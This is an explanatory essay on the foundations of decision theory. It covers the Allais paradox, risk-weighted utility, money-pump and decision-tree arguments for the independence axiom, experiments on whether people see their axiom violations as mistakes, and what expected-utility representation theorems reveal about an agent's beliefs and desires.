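0.90·u(0) + 0.10·u(5) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0), and so 0.01·u(0) + 0.10·u(5) > 0.11·u(1),

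which contradicts the first result.

Let X be a certain $1 million, and let Y be a 10/11 chance of $5 million with nothing otherwise. Gambles 1 and 2 give an 11 per cent chance of X and Y respectively, and $1 million otherwise. Gambles 3 and 4 give the same chance of X and Y respectively, and nothing otherwise. Independence therefore requires the agent to rank both pairs as it ranks X and Y. The Allais preferences violate this requirement however the agent ranks X and Y.

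*Money-Pump Arguments* has a simpler example. Someone prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with a 1/3 chance of nothing mixed into each option.

### Risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a theory in 2013 that permits the Allais preferences. List the possible results of a gamble from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is

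u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts from the worst result, which is the least it can get, and adds each possible improvement with a weight that depends on its probability. The risk function r, which sets these weights, never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², as for the rank-dependent agent from earlier sections, unlikely improvements get less weight than their probability.

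Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With squared probabilities, the four gambles get these values:

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.02 |

The agent prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3, which is the Allais pattern. After squaring, the small risk of winning nothing lowers the value of gamble 2 by about 0.02, while the chance of a larger prize adds only 0.01. The difference between chances of 0.11 and 0.10 in gambles 3 and 4 hardly matters.

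The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) motivates Buchak's theory with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting one. Expected utility theory has to describe both as people for whom the second cup adds less utility. In Buchak's theory, the second drinker can have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for no cups, one cup and two cups. If probabilities are squared, the coin toss is then worth ¼ × 2 = ½, which is less than the utility of 1 from the certain cup.

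A theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000 makes this harder to dismiss. An expected-utility maximiser who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. A risk-weighted agent can refuse the first bet and still accept the second. Suppose its utility is proportional to money, it squares probabilities, and it considers each bet on its own. It values the first bet at −100 + ¼ × 210 = −47.50 and refuses it, but accepts the second if the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

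Buchak's agents still satisfy part of the sure-thing principle. In the representation theorem for her theory, one condition ensures that each event has a unique probability. Another compares only acts that put the states in the same order from worst to best.

### The decision-tree argument

Defenders of independence usually reply by spreading the choice over time. Someone draws one of 100 tickets. If it is one of 89 tickets, the agent gets $1 million. If it is one of the other 11, the agent chooses between X and Y. A plan to choose X amounts to gamble 1, and a plan to choose Y amounts to gamble 2, so before the draw the risk-weighted agent wants to choose X. But if it reaches the choice, X is worth 1 to it and Y is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so it now prefers Y.

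The economist Peter Hammond based an argument for independence on such conflicts in 1988. Its premises concern an agent that faces a choice between X and Y with probability p and gets Z otherwise:

- Overall chances: before the uncertainty is resolved, the agent ranks plans by the lotteries they lead to.
- Fresh ranking: if the agent reaches the choice, it ranks X and Y as it would if they were its whole problem.
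- Present preference: it then chooses what it prefers at that time.
- Consistency: its later choice carries out a plan than which it preferred no other at the start.

Suppose the agent prefers X to Y. By fresh ranking and present preference, it will choose X. By consistency, it did not prefer the plan of choosing Y to the plan of choosing X. By overall chances, it does not prefer pY + (1−p)Z to pX + (1−p)Z. An agent that prefers X to Y but also prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with X must therefore violate one of the four premises. As with money pumps, calling this agent irrational also assumes that preferences which fail in one possible situation are irrational in all.

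Gustafsson combines most of this in a single principle. At any point the agent can reach, it must not follow a plan if it prefers the lottery that another available plan would lead to from there. In the example, the principle forbids planning on Y before the draw and forbids choosing X afterwards, so the agent violates it either way.

This tree does not catch everyone with the Allais preferences. Some people might be indifferent between X and Y, and they would then have no reason to abandon their plan. For them Gustafsson uses another tree, in which a fair coin decides which pair of gambles the agent faces. On heads it can have gamble 2, or gamble 1 less a small fee. On tails it can have gamble 3, or gamble 4 less a small fee. If strict preferences have some margin, as the money pumps also assumed, the agent pays the fee in both cases. Now compare the overall chances:

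| Plan | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 2 on heads, gamble 3 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Gamble 1 on heads, gamble 4 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The agent pays for chances that it could have had for free. Besides the principle about plans, the argument assumes only that replacing each result of a lottery with a worse one of the same probability makes the lottery worse. Risk-averse people can accept this assumption, and none of the Allais preferences violates it when taken separately. Buchak accepts a stronger condition.

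Neither tree establishes the independence axiom. The first shows at most that an agent who prefers X to Y should not have the opposite preference between the mixtures, but the agent could still be indifferent between them. Gustafsson gives a rule that allows this indifference. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and the value of a lottery is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or 0 if the difference is negative. A certain good outcome is better than a certain neutral one, but if we mix each half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures have value 0. This rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, and it never reverses a preference, but it is not expected utility.

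To exclude such a tie, Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance condition, which requires that improving one result of a lottery always improves the lottery. Suppose that X is better than Y but their mixtures with Z tie. Let X⁻ be slightly worse than X but still better than Y. By dominance, the mixture of X⁻ with Z is worse than the mixture of X with Z, so by transitivity it is also worse than the mixture of Y with Z. The preference for X⁻ over Y is therefore reversed when each is mixed with Z, and the first tree applies.

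In 2020 Gustafsson thought that such arguments probably could not establish completeness. *Money-Pump Arguments* later offered the pump for completeness discussed in the last section. This defence of the full independence axiom therefore now depends on the disputed claim that it is irrational to risk a loss one could later avoid.

### Sophisticated choice, resolute choice and past risks

Return to the draw with 89 winning tickets, and suppose that before it a trader offers the risk-weighted agent a certain $1 million less a fee. The fee costs the agent 0.005 units of utility. Three ways of choosing over time lead to different results:

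| | Response to the offer | If the choice between X and Y comes up | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | accepts | would take Y | consistency |
| Resolute choice | refuses | takes X, though it prefers Y | present preference |
| Machina's view | refuses | takes X and prefers it | fresh ranking |

A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction. It foresees that refusing the offer would lead to gamble 2, worth 0.9901, so it accepts the certain sum, worth 0.995. It keeps to its plan, but it knowingly pays for a certain million that it could have had for free by refusing the offer and choosing X. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* claims that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because they never depart from their plans, but it partly concedes this problem when it grants that such a plan may be dominated.

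One defence of the agent is that it could not secure the free million because it could not rely on itself to choose X later. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that only the agent's own preferences stopped it from securing the million, and that the argument is a criticism of those preferences, not of the decision to pay.

Sophisticated choice also leads agents to avoid free information. The agent could choose between gambles 1 and 2 now, or first learn whether one of the 89 tickets has come up. If it learned that none had, it would choose Y, so waiting amounts to taking gamble 2. Because it prefers gamble 1, it chooses that gamble now, without the information.

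Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in a 1990 book, avoids both losses. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even where it would have chosen differently without a plan. In the example, it refuses the trader's offer and takes X if the choice comes up, so it gets $1 million whatever happens and pays nothing.

Machina argued in 1989 that agents who violate independence need not abandon their plans, because risks they have already borne can still matter to them. On this view, an agent that reaches the choice between X and Y should rank them as it ranked gambles 1 and 2, rather than as if it were starting afresh, because it has just run a risk in which 89 tickets would have paid $1 million. It therefore takes X and, unlike McClennen's agent, prefers X at the time.

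In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies to several versions of resolute choice. He thinks an agent that acts against its preference at the time is irrational, because its preferences should already include everything it cares about. The agent might answer that following its plan is better than having made no plan. But by then it is choosing between following the plan and Y, and it prefers Y.

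If the agent instead changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it comes to prefer X, it has escaped by giving up the preferences in question, which Gustafsson counts as a success for the argument. If the plan makes it impossible to choose Y, then the agent could bind itself at the start, an option the original tree did not contain. A trader could also make that option too costly to use.

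Finally, the agent might value keeping to a plan for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because the agent made the plan to avoid the risk in gamble 2, and that reason is gone once the agent knows that none of the 89 tickets came up. He would presumably object to Machina's agent in the same way, since a chance that did not come up resembles a sunk cost.

As Gustafsson acknowledges, this last reply goes beyond structural requirements on preferences, because it restricts what an agent may care about. Someone who thinks that past risks or past commitments can matter has no reason to accept it. But the decision-tree argument is not simply circular, because the draw changes the agent's situation. Before the draw, one of the 89 tickets might still come up, so an agent can reasonably take them into account. Once the draw has ruled them out, it is harder to explain why they should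 affect the choice between X and Y. Someone who thinks they shouldn't but keeps the Allais preferences has to choose in the sophisticated way and will sometimes end up worse off as a result.

*On The Independence Axiom* concludes from resolute choice that avoiding exploitation requires only what the essay calls "sequential coherence", not independence. On this account, an agent's coherence depends on its rule for choosing over time as well as its rule for evaluating gambles. The example supports this, because a sophisticated agent pays the fee and a resolute agent keeps its money, even though both square the probabilities. But Hammond and Gustafsson also require an agent to choose what it prefers at each point, and resolute choice avoids exploitation by rejecting that requirement.

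The essay's own example of a resolute agent, an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth, is less convincing. She acts as if her utility were the logarithm of wealth when her gains and losses are proportional to her wealth, and as if it were proportional to wealth when they are fixed sums. The essay says that she violates independence because her utility function depends on her circumstances. But in each situation she maximises the expected value of a single function, and so satisfies independence. Her attitude to a given sum differs between situations because the sum gives her different opportunities afterwards, and a full description of the outcomes would include those opportunities.

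### Adding disappointment to the outcome

Another reply is to keep independence and redescribe the outcomes. Someone who wins nothing in gamble 2 has given up a certain million and may be bitterly disappointed, while winning nothing in gamble 4 is no surprise. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the earlier contradiction disappears.

Let d be the utility of winning nothing after giving up a guaranteed $1 million, and keep the utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the other outcomes. Gamble 1 is then better than gamble 2 if 1 > 0.01d + 0.2 + 0.89, that is, if d < −9. So the disappointment would have to be more than nine times as bad as winning $1 million is good. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, d only has to be below −1, and gamble 4 is still better than gamble 3.

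This person chooses consistently in the decision tree. If she reaches the choice between X and Y, she again gives up a certain million by choosing Y. With the original utilities, she then prefers X if 1 > (10/11) × 2 + d/11, or equivalently if d is below −9. This is also the condition for preferring gamble 1, so anyone who prefers it will still prefer X after the draw.

One standard objection, discussed in the last section, is that the axioms exclude nothing if outcomes can be divided as finely as we like. Under Gustafsson's test for outcomes, the reply succeeds only if such disappointment is rational. The other standard objection, which Broome raised, is that the theorem needs preferences over lotteries that could not exist. One such lottery has the prize "nothing, after giving up a certain million" in a choice where nobody offered a certain million.

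Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson use Jeffrey's theory, in which agents have preferences over propositions rather than ordinary lotteries, and add propositions about what would have happened. An agent can then prefer "I took the risk and got nothing, and I would not otherwise have had a guaranteed prize" to "I took the risk and got nothing, and I would otherwise have had a guaranteed prize". Such an agent can have the Allais preferences and still satisfy Jeffrey's averaging formula.

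### Are violations mistakes?

The Allais choices would be weak evidence against the independence axiom if people who make them would correct them after learning about it. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that many people kept these choices even after reading an argument for the sure-thing principle, and Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse found the same in larger experiments from 2024 on. But when Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2021) showed people the same choices both as simple lotteries and in stages, participants on average revised their answers towards independence.

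Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) tested six axioms with 110 laboratory subjects, in three stages. Subjects first said whether they wanted rules based on the axioms to determine some of their choices. They could also pick control rules, which prescribed the opposite. Next they chose between lotteries themselves. Finally, they saw where their choices conflicted with a rule they had picked, and could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Their answers at every stage affected their earnings.

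Subjects picked 85 per cent of the axioms and 10 per cent of the control rules. In 468 cases their lottery choices violated an axiom they had picked. They changed the lottery choice to fit the axiom in 218 of these cases, dropped the axiom in 59, and did neither in 191. When their choices violated a control rule they had picked, they changed the choice in 25 cases and dropped the rule in 44. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that subjects themselves consider many of their violations mistakes.

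Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reproduced these figures from the original data and then analysed each axiom separately, allowing for each subject having given many answers. Subjects corrected their choices more often for the axiom than for its control rule only with transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter is a different axiom from von Neumann–Morgenstern independence, under which adding a third option should not change someone's choice between the first two. For von Neumann–Morgenstern independence, there was no significant difference. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's separate online experiment on that axiom, 75 per cent of subjects picked it and 25 per cent picked its control rule, but they changed 31 per cent of the conflicting choices in both cases.

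This doesn't show that violations of independence are deliberate. Only 14 per cent of the laboratory subjects, about 15 people, picked the control rule for independence, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of axioms that involve lotteries within lotteries. Their new experiment, with 451 subjects, confirmed the original findings for irrelevant alternatives but did not test our independence axiom.

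In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed the design because they thought it favoured the axioms. They left out the control rules because these may have made the axioms look good by comparison, and they let subjects revise all their answers, not only the conflicting ones. They classed a violation as a mistake if the subject finally endorsed the axiom and changed the lottery choices to fit it, and as intentional if the subject finally rejected the axiom and kept violating it.

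The main analysis covered 237 subjects and four axioms, or 948 cases. Subjects did not violate the axiom in 59 per cent of these cases, and their answers had no clear interpretation in 16 per cent. Of the remaining quarter, 70 per cent were intentional violations and 30 per cent were mistakes.

Branch independence, one of the four axioms, rules out the Allais preferences. It requires that if two lotteries give the same prize with the same probability, replacing that prize with the same new prize in both leaves their ranking unchanged. At first, 40 per cent of subjects endorsed it, the lowest figure for any of the axioms, and about 91 per cent of its interpretable violations were intentional.

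These percentages depend on which subjects are included and how they are classified. When Herweg and colleagues included only subjects who had endorsed branch independence at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell to 62.5 per cent, which is not significantly different from half. Herweg and colleagues also classify a subject who rejects an axiom, violates it and then changes nothing as an intentional violator, but they classify subjects as mistaken only if they revise a choice. Fatigue could therefore inflate the intentional share. It can't account for every intentional case, because in 29 per cent of them the subjects had changed their minds about the axiom.

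Together, the experiments provide little evidence that people who violate independence would generally regard doing so as an error. They don't settle whether those people have good reasons for their choices, which is the question the decision-tree argument addresses.

### Continuity

Violations of continuity usually involve outcomes that matter incomparably more than others. One example is the traveller from an earlier section, who likes coffee on her journey but would not accept even the smallest extra risk of death to get it.

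*Money-Pump Arguments* argues that a single offer can exploit such preferences. Suppose the traveller has a ticket that includes coffee and carries a one-in-a-billion risk of death. A trader offers to remove the risk if she gives up the coffee, and she accepts. She would accept however small the risk was, so the trader can get her coffee in exchange for a change as close to nothing as he likes. In the reverse case, someone pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of something infinitely good, as in Pascal's argument that any chance of eternal life justifies betting on God.

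Gustafsson rightly calls this only "almost a money-pump argument". The traveller gives up her coffee but gets a safer journey, which she cares about more, so her strategy is not dominated. To conclude that she is irrational, Gustafsson needs an extra principle, that one should not give up a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the chances. He admits that this may be less plausible than the principle behind ordinary money pumps, but argues that someone with an infinitely strong preference would give up any finite amount for any increase in the chance of getting what they prefer, which he finds fanatical. The traveller can reply that putting safety first means being willing to do this.

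Almost any two real journeys differ slightly in risk, so her taste for coffee would hardly ever affect what she does. This is another reason her preferences are strange in practice, but it doesn't make them incoherent.

Without continuity, a weaker form of expected utility remains. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence have a lexicographic representation. For finitely many outcomes, this is a list of utility functions. The agent ranks lotteries by their expected value on the first function, uses the second to break ties, and so on. The cone of differences from the section on desirable gambles gives a proof:

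1. By independence and transitivity, the positive multiples of differences X − Y with X ≻ Y form a convex cone that doesn't contain zero. If the agent has any strict preference, we can draw a flat boundary through the origin with the whole cone on one side of it or on it. The coefficients of the boundary are the first utility function.
2. If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, their difference lies on the boundary. Otherwise, adding a large enough multiple of it, or of its opposite, to a strict preference would give a difference on the wrong side, although by independence the result would still be a strict preference.
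3. So if the first function gives two lotteries different expected values, the agent strictly prefers one of them, by completeness, and it must be the one with the higher value.
4. The remaining differences lie in the boundary, which has one dimension fewer. We repeat the argument there until no strict preferences are left.

With n outcomes, the differences have n−1 dimensions, so n−1 utility functions are always enough. The traveller needs two, one for survival and one for coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other representations that allow infinite values. Paul Bartha, for example, compares the utilities of two options as a ratio, with both measured from a third, worse option, and lets this ratio be infinite. His theory keeps all the standard axioms except continuity.

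The lexicographic representation also explains why nobody has found an ordinary money pump against the traveller. Suppose that, in a finite list of lotteries, any two that differ in the chance of survival differ by at least one in a trillion. If survival has a utility of 1 and coffee adds less than one in a trillion, expected utility ranks every lottery on the list exactly as she does. She therefore chooses like some expected-utility maximiser in any finite sequence of offers, and a trader who could lead her to a dominated strategy could do the same to that maximiser. How small the utility of coffee must be depends on the list, and no single value works for the infinite set of all lotteries.

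## What an expected-utility representation says about an agent

The traveller who puts safety before coffee ranks any finite list of lotteries just as some expected-utility maximiser would, even though she would not accept the smallest extra risk of death for a drink. So a formula can fit an agent's choices without describing what the agent cares about. It helps to separate three claims:

- Fit: there are probabilities and utilities whose expected values rank the options as the agent does.
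- Attitudes: these probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief, and these utilities measure how strongly it desires the outcomes.
- Calculation: the agent forms its preferences by multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the products.

The representation theorems prove only that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility description. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one. They also imagine a Sherlock Holmes who satisfies all the axioms. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. We would derive the same probabilities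 and utilities from his preferences as before the blow, but they would no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

An agent that has beliefs and utilities need not calculate expected utilities either. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* notes that multiplying and adding is only one way an agent's preferences could come to match its beliefs and utilities. Habit might produce the same match.

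### Different probabilities for the same preferences

For lotteries, preferences fix the utilities up to a positive affine transformation. For acts, Savage's theorem also yields a probability for each event, which is unique only among representations that give an outcome the same utility in every state. Without that restriction, almost any probabilities can represent the same preferences when paired with suitable utilities.

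An agent might give rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each, and assign utilities of 0, 6 and 8 to Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. We can also represent this agent with a probability of 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for dry weather. Multiplying every utility in the rain by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and every utility in dry weather by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 keeps every expected utility the same.

| | Original utility in either state | Reworked utility if it rains | Reworked utility if it stays dry |
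|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bangkok | 6 | 3.75 | 15 |
| Cardiff | 8 | 5 | 20 |

An act that yields X in the rain and Y in dry weather now has the expected utility

0.8 × 0.625·u(X) + 0.2 × 2.5·u(Y) = 0.5·u(X) + 0.5·u(Y),

which is what it had before. "Bangkok if it rains, Cardiff if not", for instance, is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7 on the original numbers and 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 20 = 7 on the new ones. Since no act changes its value, every ranking stays the same. The method works for any new probabilities that are positive wherever the old ones were.

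The earlier agent with the umbrella and the ice cream also had indeterminate probabilities, but it violated monotonicity. This agent violates no axiom. It prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam in either weather, and Savage's P3 restricts only this order, not the size of the differences between the outcomes.

People with different beliefs and needs can have the same preferences. Suppose a farmer is indifferent between winning £100 if the summer is wet and winning £100 if it is dry. She may consider the two equally likely, or she may think a wet summer is four times as likely but need the money four times as much in a dry one. De Finetti's method cannot distinguish these cases, because her fair price for a bet that pays £1 if the summer is wet is £0.50 in both.

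Savage would tell us to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "£100 in a drought" and "£100 in a wet summer" are different outcomes with different utilities. But his theorem would then require preferences over impossible acts, such as one that yields "£100 in a drought" when the summer is wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal tension in Savage's framework, because adding detail to the outcomes makes more of the required acts nonsensical.

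### Zynda's rival beliefs

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that the same preferences also fit beliefs that break the laws of probability, even if the utilities stay the same. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a version that replaces each probability p with 9p + 1. The agent then believes a certain event to degree 10 and an impossible one to degree 1. If rain and dry weather each had probability 0.5, the agent now believes in each to degree 5.5. These degrees add up to 11, although the agent believes to degree 10 that one of the two will happen.

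With such beliefs the agent needs a different rule. For each event on which an act has a single result, it multiplies the result's utility by its belief in the event, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the answers. Since

(9p + 1)·u − u = 9p·u,

every act gets nine times its ordinary expected utility. "Bangkok if it rains, Cardiff if not" gets (5.5 × 6 − 6) + (5.5 × 8 − 8) = 63, which is nine times 7. So if a person's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, we can describe them as an expected-utility maximiser with probabilities, or as someone with neither probabilities nor that rule.

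One might reply that this is the same agent in different notation. We normally measure length so that the numbers add when we lay two rods end to end. If we instead used 10 to the power of the length in metres, the numbers would multiply. We would have to rewrite the laws of physics that mention length, but the rods would be the same. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* applies the same idea to beliefs. It counts two decision theories as equivalent if there is a translation between them, meaning a fixed conversion of the belief numbers and another of the utility numbers that together turn each case one theory allows into a case the other allows, with the same preferences.

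Zynda's agent passes this test. The agent with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 fails it, because a fixed conversion would have to turn 0.5 into both 0.8 and 0.2, and Cardiff's utility of 8 into both 5 and 20. Now suppose an agent believes in rain and in dry weather to degree √0.5 each, about 0.71, and follows Buchak's rule with squared weights. Squaring turns 0.71 back into 0.5, so the agent has the same preferences as the ordinary maximiser. On the usual reading of Buchak's theory, however, its psychology is different, because it has a real aversion to risk that cancels out its inflated beliefs.

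Zynda suggested treating as real at most what all the fitting representations have in common. Many philosophers think this leaves only the order in which an agent ranks things as more or less likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that we could then no longer say that someone finds one thing much more likely than another, and such differences explain behaviour. For example, nobody needs to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney as the likelier alien takes longer, presumably because the two degrees of belief are so close.

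"Twice as likely" can have a meaning on the ordinary probability scale even though the numbers 9p + 1 do not preserve ratios. Similarly, adding lengths in metres is meaningful even though lengths on an exponential scale do not add.

### Meacham and Weisberg's case against the theorems

Philosophers have used representation theorems to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are, and to justify maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems can do neither.

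The evidence is against defining a person's degrees of belief and utilities as the numbers that represent their preferences, if the definition is meant as psychology. People violate the axioms, and many everyday choices are hard to reconcile with any sensible utilities. For example, some drivers go three miles further for petrol that costs $0.10 less per gallon, and spend more on the extra driving than they save. Beliefs and desires are also connected to much besides preference. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

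A more cautious version is that the numbers only approximate people's beliefs and desires. But Meacham and Weisberg think rank-dependent theories, and others of similar simplicity, predict choices better, though they acknowledge that some researchers disagree. The most cautious version concerns only what our beliefs and desires would be if our preferences satisfied the axioms. There is no evidence for or against this version, since the people it describes are so unlike us.

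One can avoid the evidence by defining "degree of belief" and "utility" as the numbers in the theorem. Then anyone who violates the axioms has no degrees of belief or utilities, and anyone who has them maximises expected utility by definition. The rule that one should maximise expected utility would no longer be advice, because nobody it applied to could break it.

The argument for the rule has a similar gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Zynda, gives it three premises: rational preferences satisfy the axioms; preferences that satisfy the axioms have an expected-utility representation; and people whose preferences have such a representation really have the beliefs and desires it describes. The theorem proves only the second premise. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, who would maximise his expected utility by drinking the fine whisky in front of him but pours it down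 the sink. If his preferences as a whole match those of a puritan who maximises expected utility, he has violated no axiom, even though he has acted against his own desires.

The philosopher David Christensen tried to close the gap with a norm instead of a claim about psychology. If you are more confident in B than in A, you ought to prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A. But this norm constrains only how you rank events by confidence. If probabilities p satisfy it, then so do the numbers 1/(1−p) − 2, with a separate value for certainty, where the formula is undefined. These numbers are not probabilities, since they assign −1 to an impossible event and 0 to an even chance.

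Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem is beside the point if the conclusion is only that we should act as if we maximised expected utility, because acting this way just means satisfying the axioms, which the argument already assumed. They are right that the theorem adds no new requirement, but it helps someone who accepts the axioms work out unfamiliar preferences from familiar ones. In the three-city example, the utility of Bangkok determines the ranking of every lottery.

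The theorems may also help with measurement. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, distinguishes justifying claims about rational belief and desire from measuring their degrees, and thinks that decision theorists have rarely recognised the difference. If we already have reason to believe that someone's preferences come from their beliefs and desires in the way the formula describes, a representation theorem shows which choices will reveal the degrees of those beliefs and desires, but it doesn't give us that reason.

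We need another kind of argument to justify following the rule with desires one already has. One such argument is that if someone takes the same kind of gamble many times, with independent results, the average gain is very likely to be close to the expected utility of a single gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument gives little guidance on choosing a career or a spouse, which people do only a few times. The argument also assumes that what one gains on one occasion does not affect the value of gains on another. Meacham and Weisberg would rather assess the rule as we assess principles in ethics, by weighing its advantages and checking it against our judgements about cases.

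### Taking preferences as basic

Some decision theorists, whom *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls constructivists, think that probabilities and utilities only describe a pattern in preferences, so they see no gap to close. The philosopher Patrick Maher called attributing probabilities and utilities to someone "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On this view, Holmes's beliefs and desires cannot have changed in any sense that matters to decision theory, since his preferences have not. The farmer's two descriptions do not compete either, and we can use whichever is more convenient.

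Constructivists can also answer the complaint that the rule becomes trivial by saying that the axioms contain all the advice, and that people can fail to satisfy them. Meacham and Weisberg object that this advice never tells an agent which option to take, because every option maximises expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. That is true of a choice considered in isolation, but most agents have other preferences, which can rule options out. Someone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 in Allais's example must choose gamble 3 over gamble 4 to keep that preference and satisfy independence.

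Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raise a harder case for constructivists by imagining a person who is indifferent between all outcomes. She can surely still think that rain is more likely than snow, but she has no preference that could reveal this belief. Savage's P5 excludes her from his theorem, and a constructivist has to say that she has no degrees of belief at all.

### Preference as choice and as judgement

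An agent's preferences can be read as facts about what it does or about what it thinks. Reading them as choices guarantees completeness, but the difficulty then arises for another axiom instead.

In Raz's example, the options are a legal career (A), the same career with a slightly lower salary (A−), and a career in music (B). Suppose the person chooses B over A, A− over B, and A over A−. If each choice reveals a strict preference, her preferences form a cycle. If the two choices that involve music reveal only weak preferences, her preferences still violate transitivity. If preferences are judgements, she may strictly prefer A to A− but not rank B against either of them, even as equally good. Her preferences then violate only completeness.

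Completeness is demanding if it is read as a requirement on judgements. An agent would have to be able to compare, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers think that rationality restricts the judgements we make but does not oblige us to make them. Following Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that there is some way to fill the gaps without violating the other requirements of rationality.

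The agent with a gap between Bangkok and an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam meets this condition, because it can adopt either of its two utility functions. If independence is among the requirements, someone with the Allais preferences cannot meet it, even if they have gaps elsewhere. Each way of filling the gaps that satisfies all the axioms has its own expected-utility representation. These representations all rank options that the agent does not rank, so none of them accurately describes the agent's current preferences.

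On the judgement reading, it also matters what the judgements are about. Suppose someone compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty. They might find B at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and A better than C. Some philosophers conclude that rationality does not require transitivity. Broome again replies that we should describe the options more fully if the comparison changes what a car offers, and otherwise call the judgements inconsistent. This protects transitivity, but a critic can now ask whether any preferences could violate it.

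### The charge of emptiness

Meacham and Weisberg describe shoppers who will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but won't make the same drive to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We can make these choices consistent by supposing that the shoppers get a special pleasure from a large percentage discount. But if we always add whatever desire would make the behaviour consistent, utility is "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and the claim that people maximise it is trivial.

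Rohin Shah, who raised the issue in a debate about advanced AI, gave an extreme version. In it, an outcome is a whole history of the world, including everything the agent does. A history has utility 1 if the agent does in it exactly what it would in fact do in those circumstances, and every other history has utility 0. The agent's actual behaviour then has an expected utility of 1, the maximum, whatever the probabilities are. The job candidate who paid the dean $60 to get back to her original contract maximises a function of this kind, and so does a machine that only twitches.

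The axioms still constrain preferences when the list of outcomes is fixed. If the outcomes are nothing, $1 million and $5 million, no utilities fit the Allais preferences. But when each outcome includes the options that were on offer, "Cardiff instead of Bangkok" and "Cardiff instead of Amsterdam" are different outcomes, so no outcome comes up in two choices and the agent's choices cannot violate transitivity. The function with values 1 and 0 also ranks every lottery over histories, but the observer has seen only what the agent does and has made up nearly all of these rankings.

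Broome answers that two outcomes are different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, the same limit on dividing outcomes that we met with money pumps. If it is irrational for the shoppers to care which purchase a $10 saving comes from, both trips offer them the same exchange, a drive for $10. They prefer to make this exchange in one case and not to make it in the other, and no utility function can represent both preferences. Buying the computer leaves them with less money, but this doesn't explain their preferences, because it should make $10 worth slightly more to them. If it is rational to enjoy a bargain for its own sake, however, the outcomes differ and the shoppers don't violate the axioms.

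Under this rule, the candidate's behaviour is again a failure. If it is irrational to want the series of swaps for its own sake, she has paid $60 for a contract she already had. But if there is no reason to care whether the twitching machine twitches left or right, all its histories count as one outcome. The machine may then be indifferent between everything it could do, which would make its twitching as consistent as any other behaviour. So even with Broome's restriction, we cannot show that an agent's behaviour violates the axioms until we know something the agent cares about, such as money.

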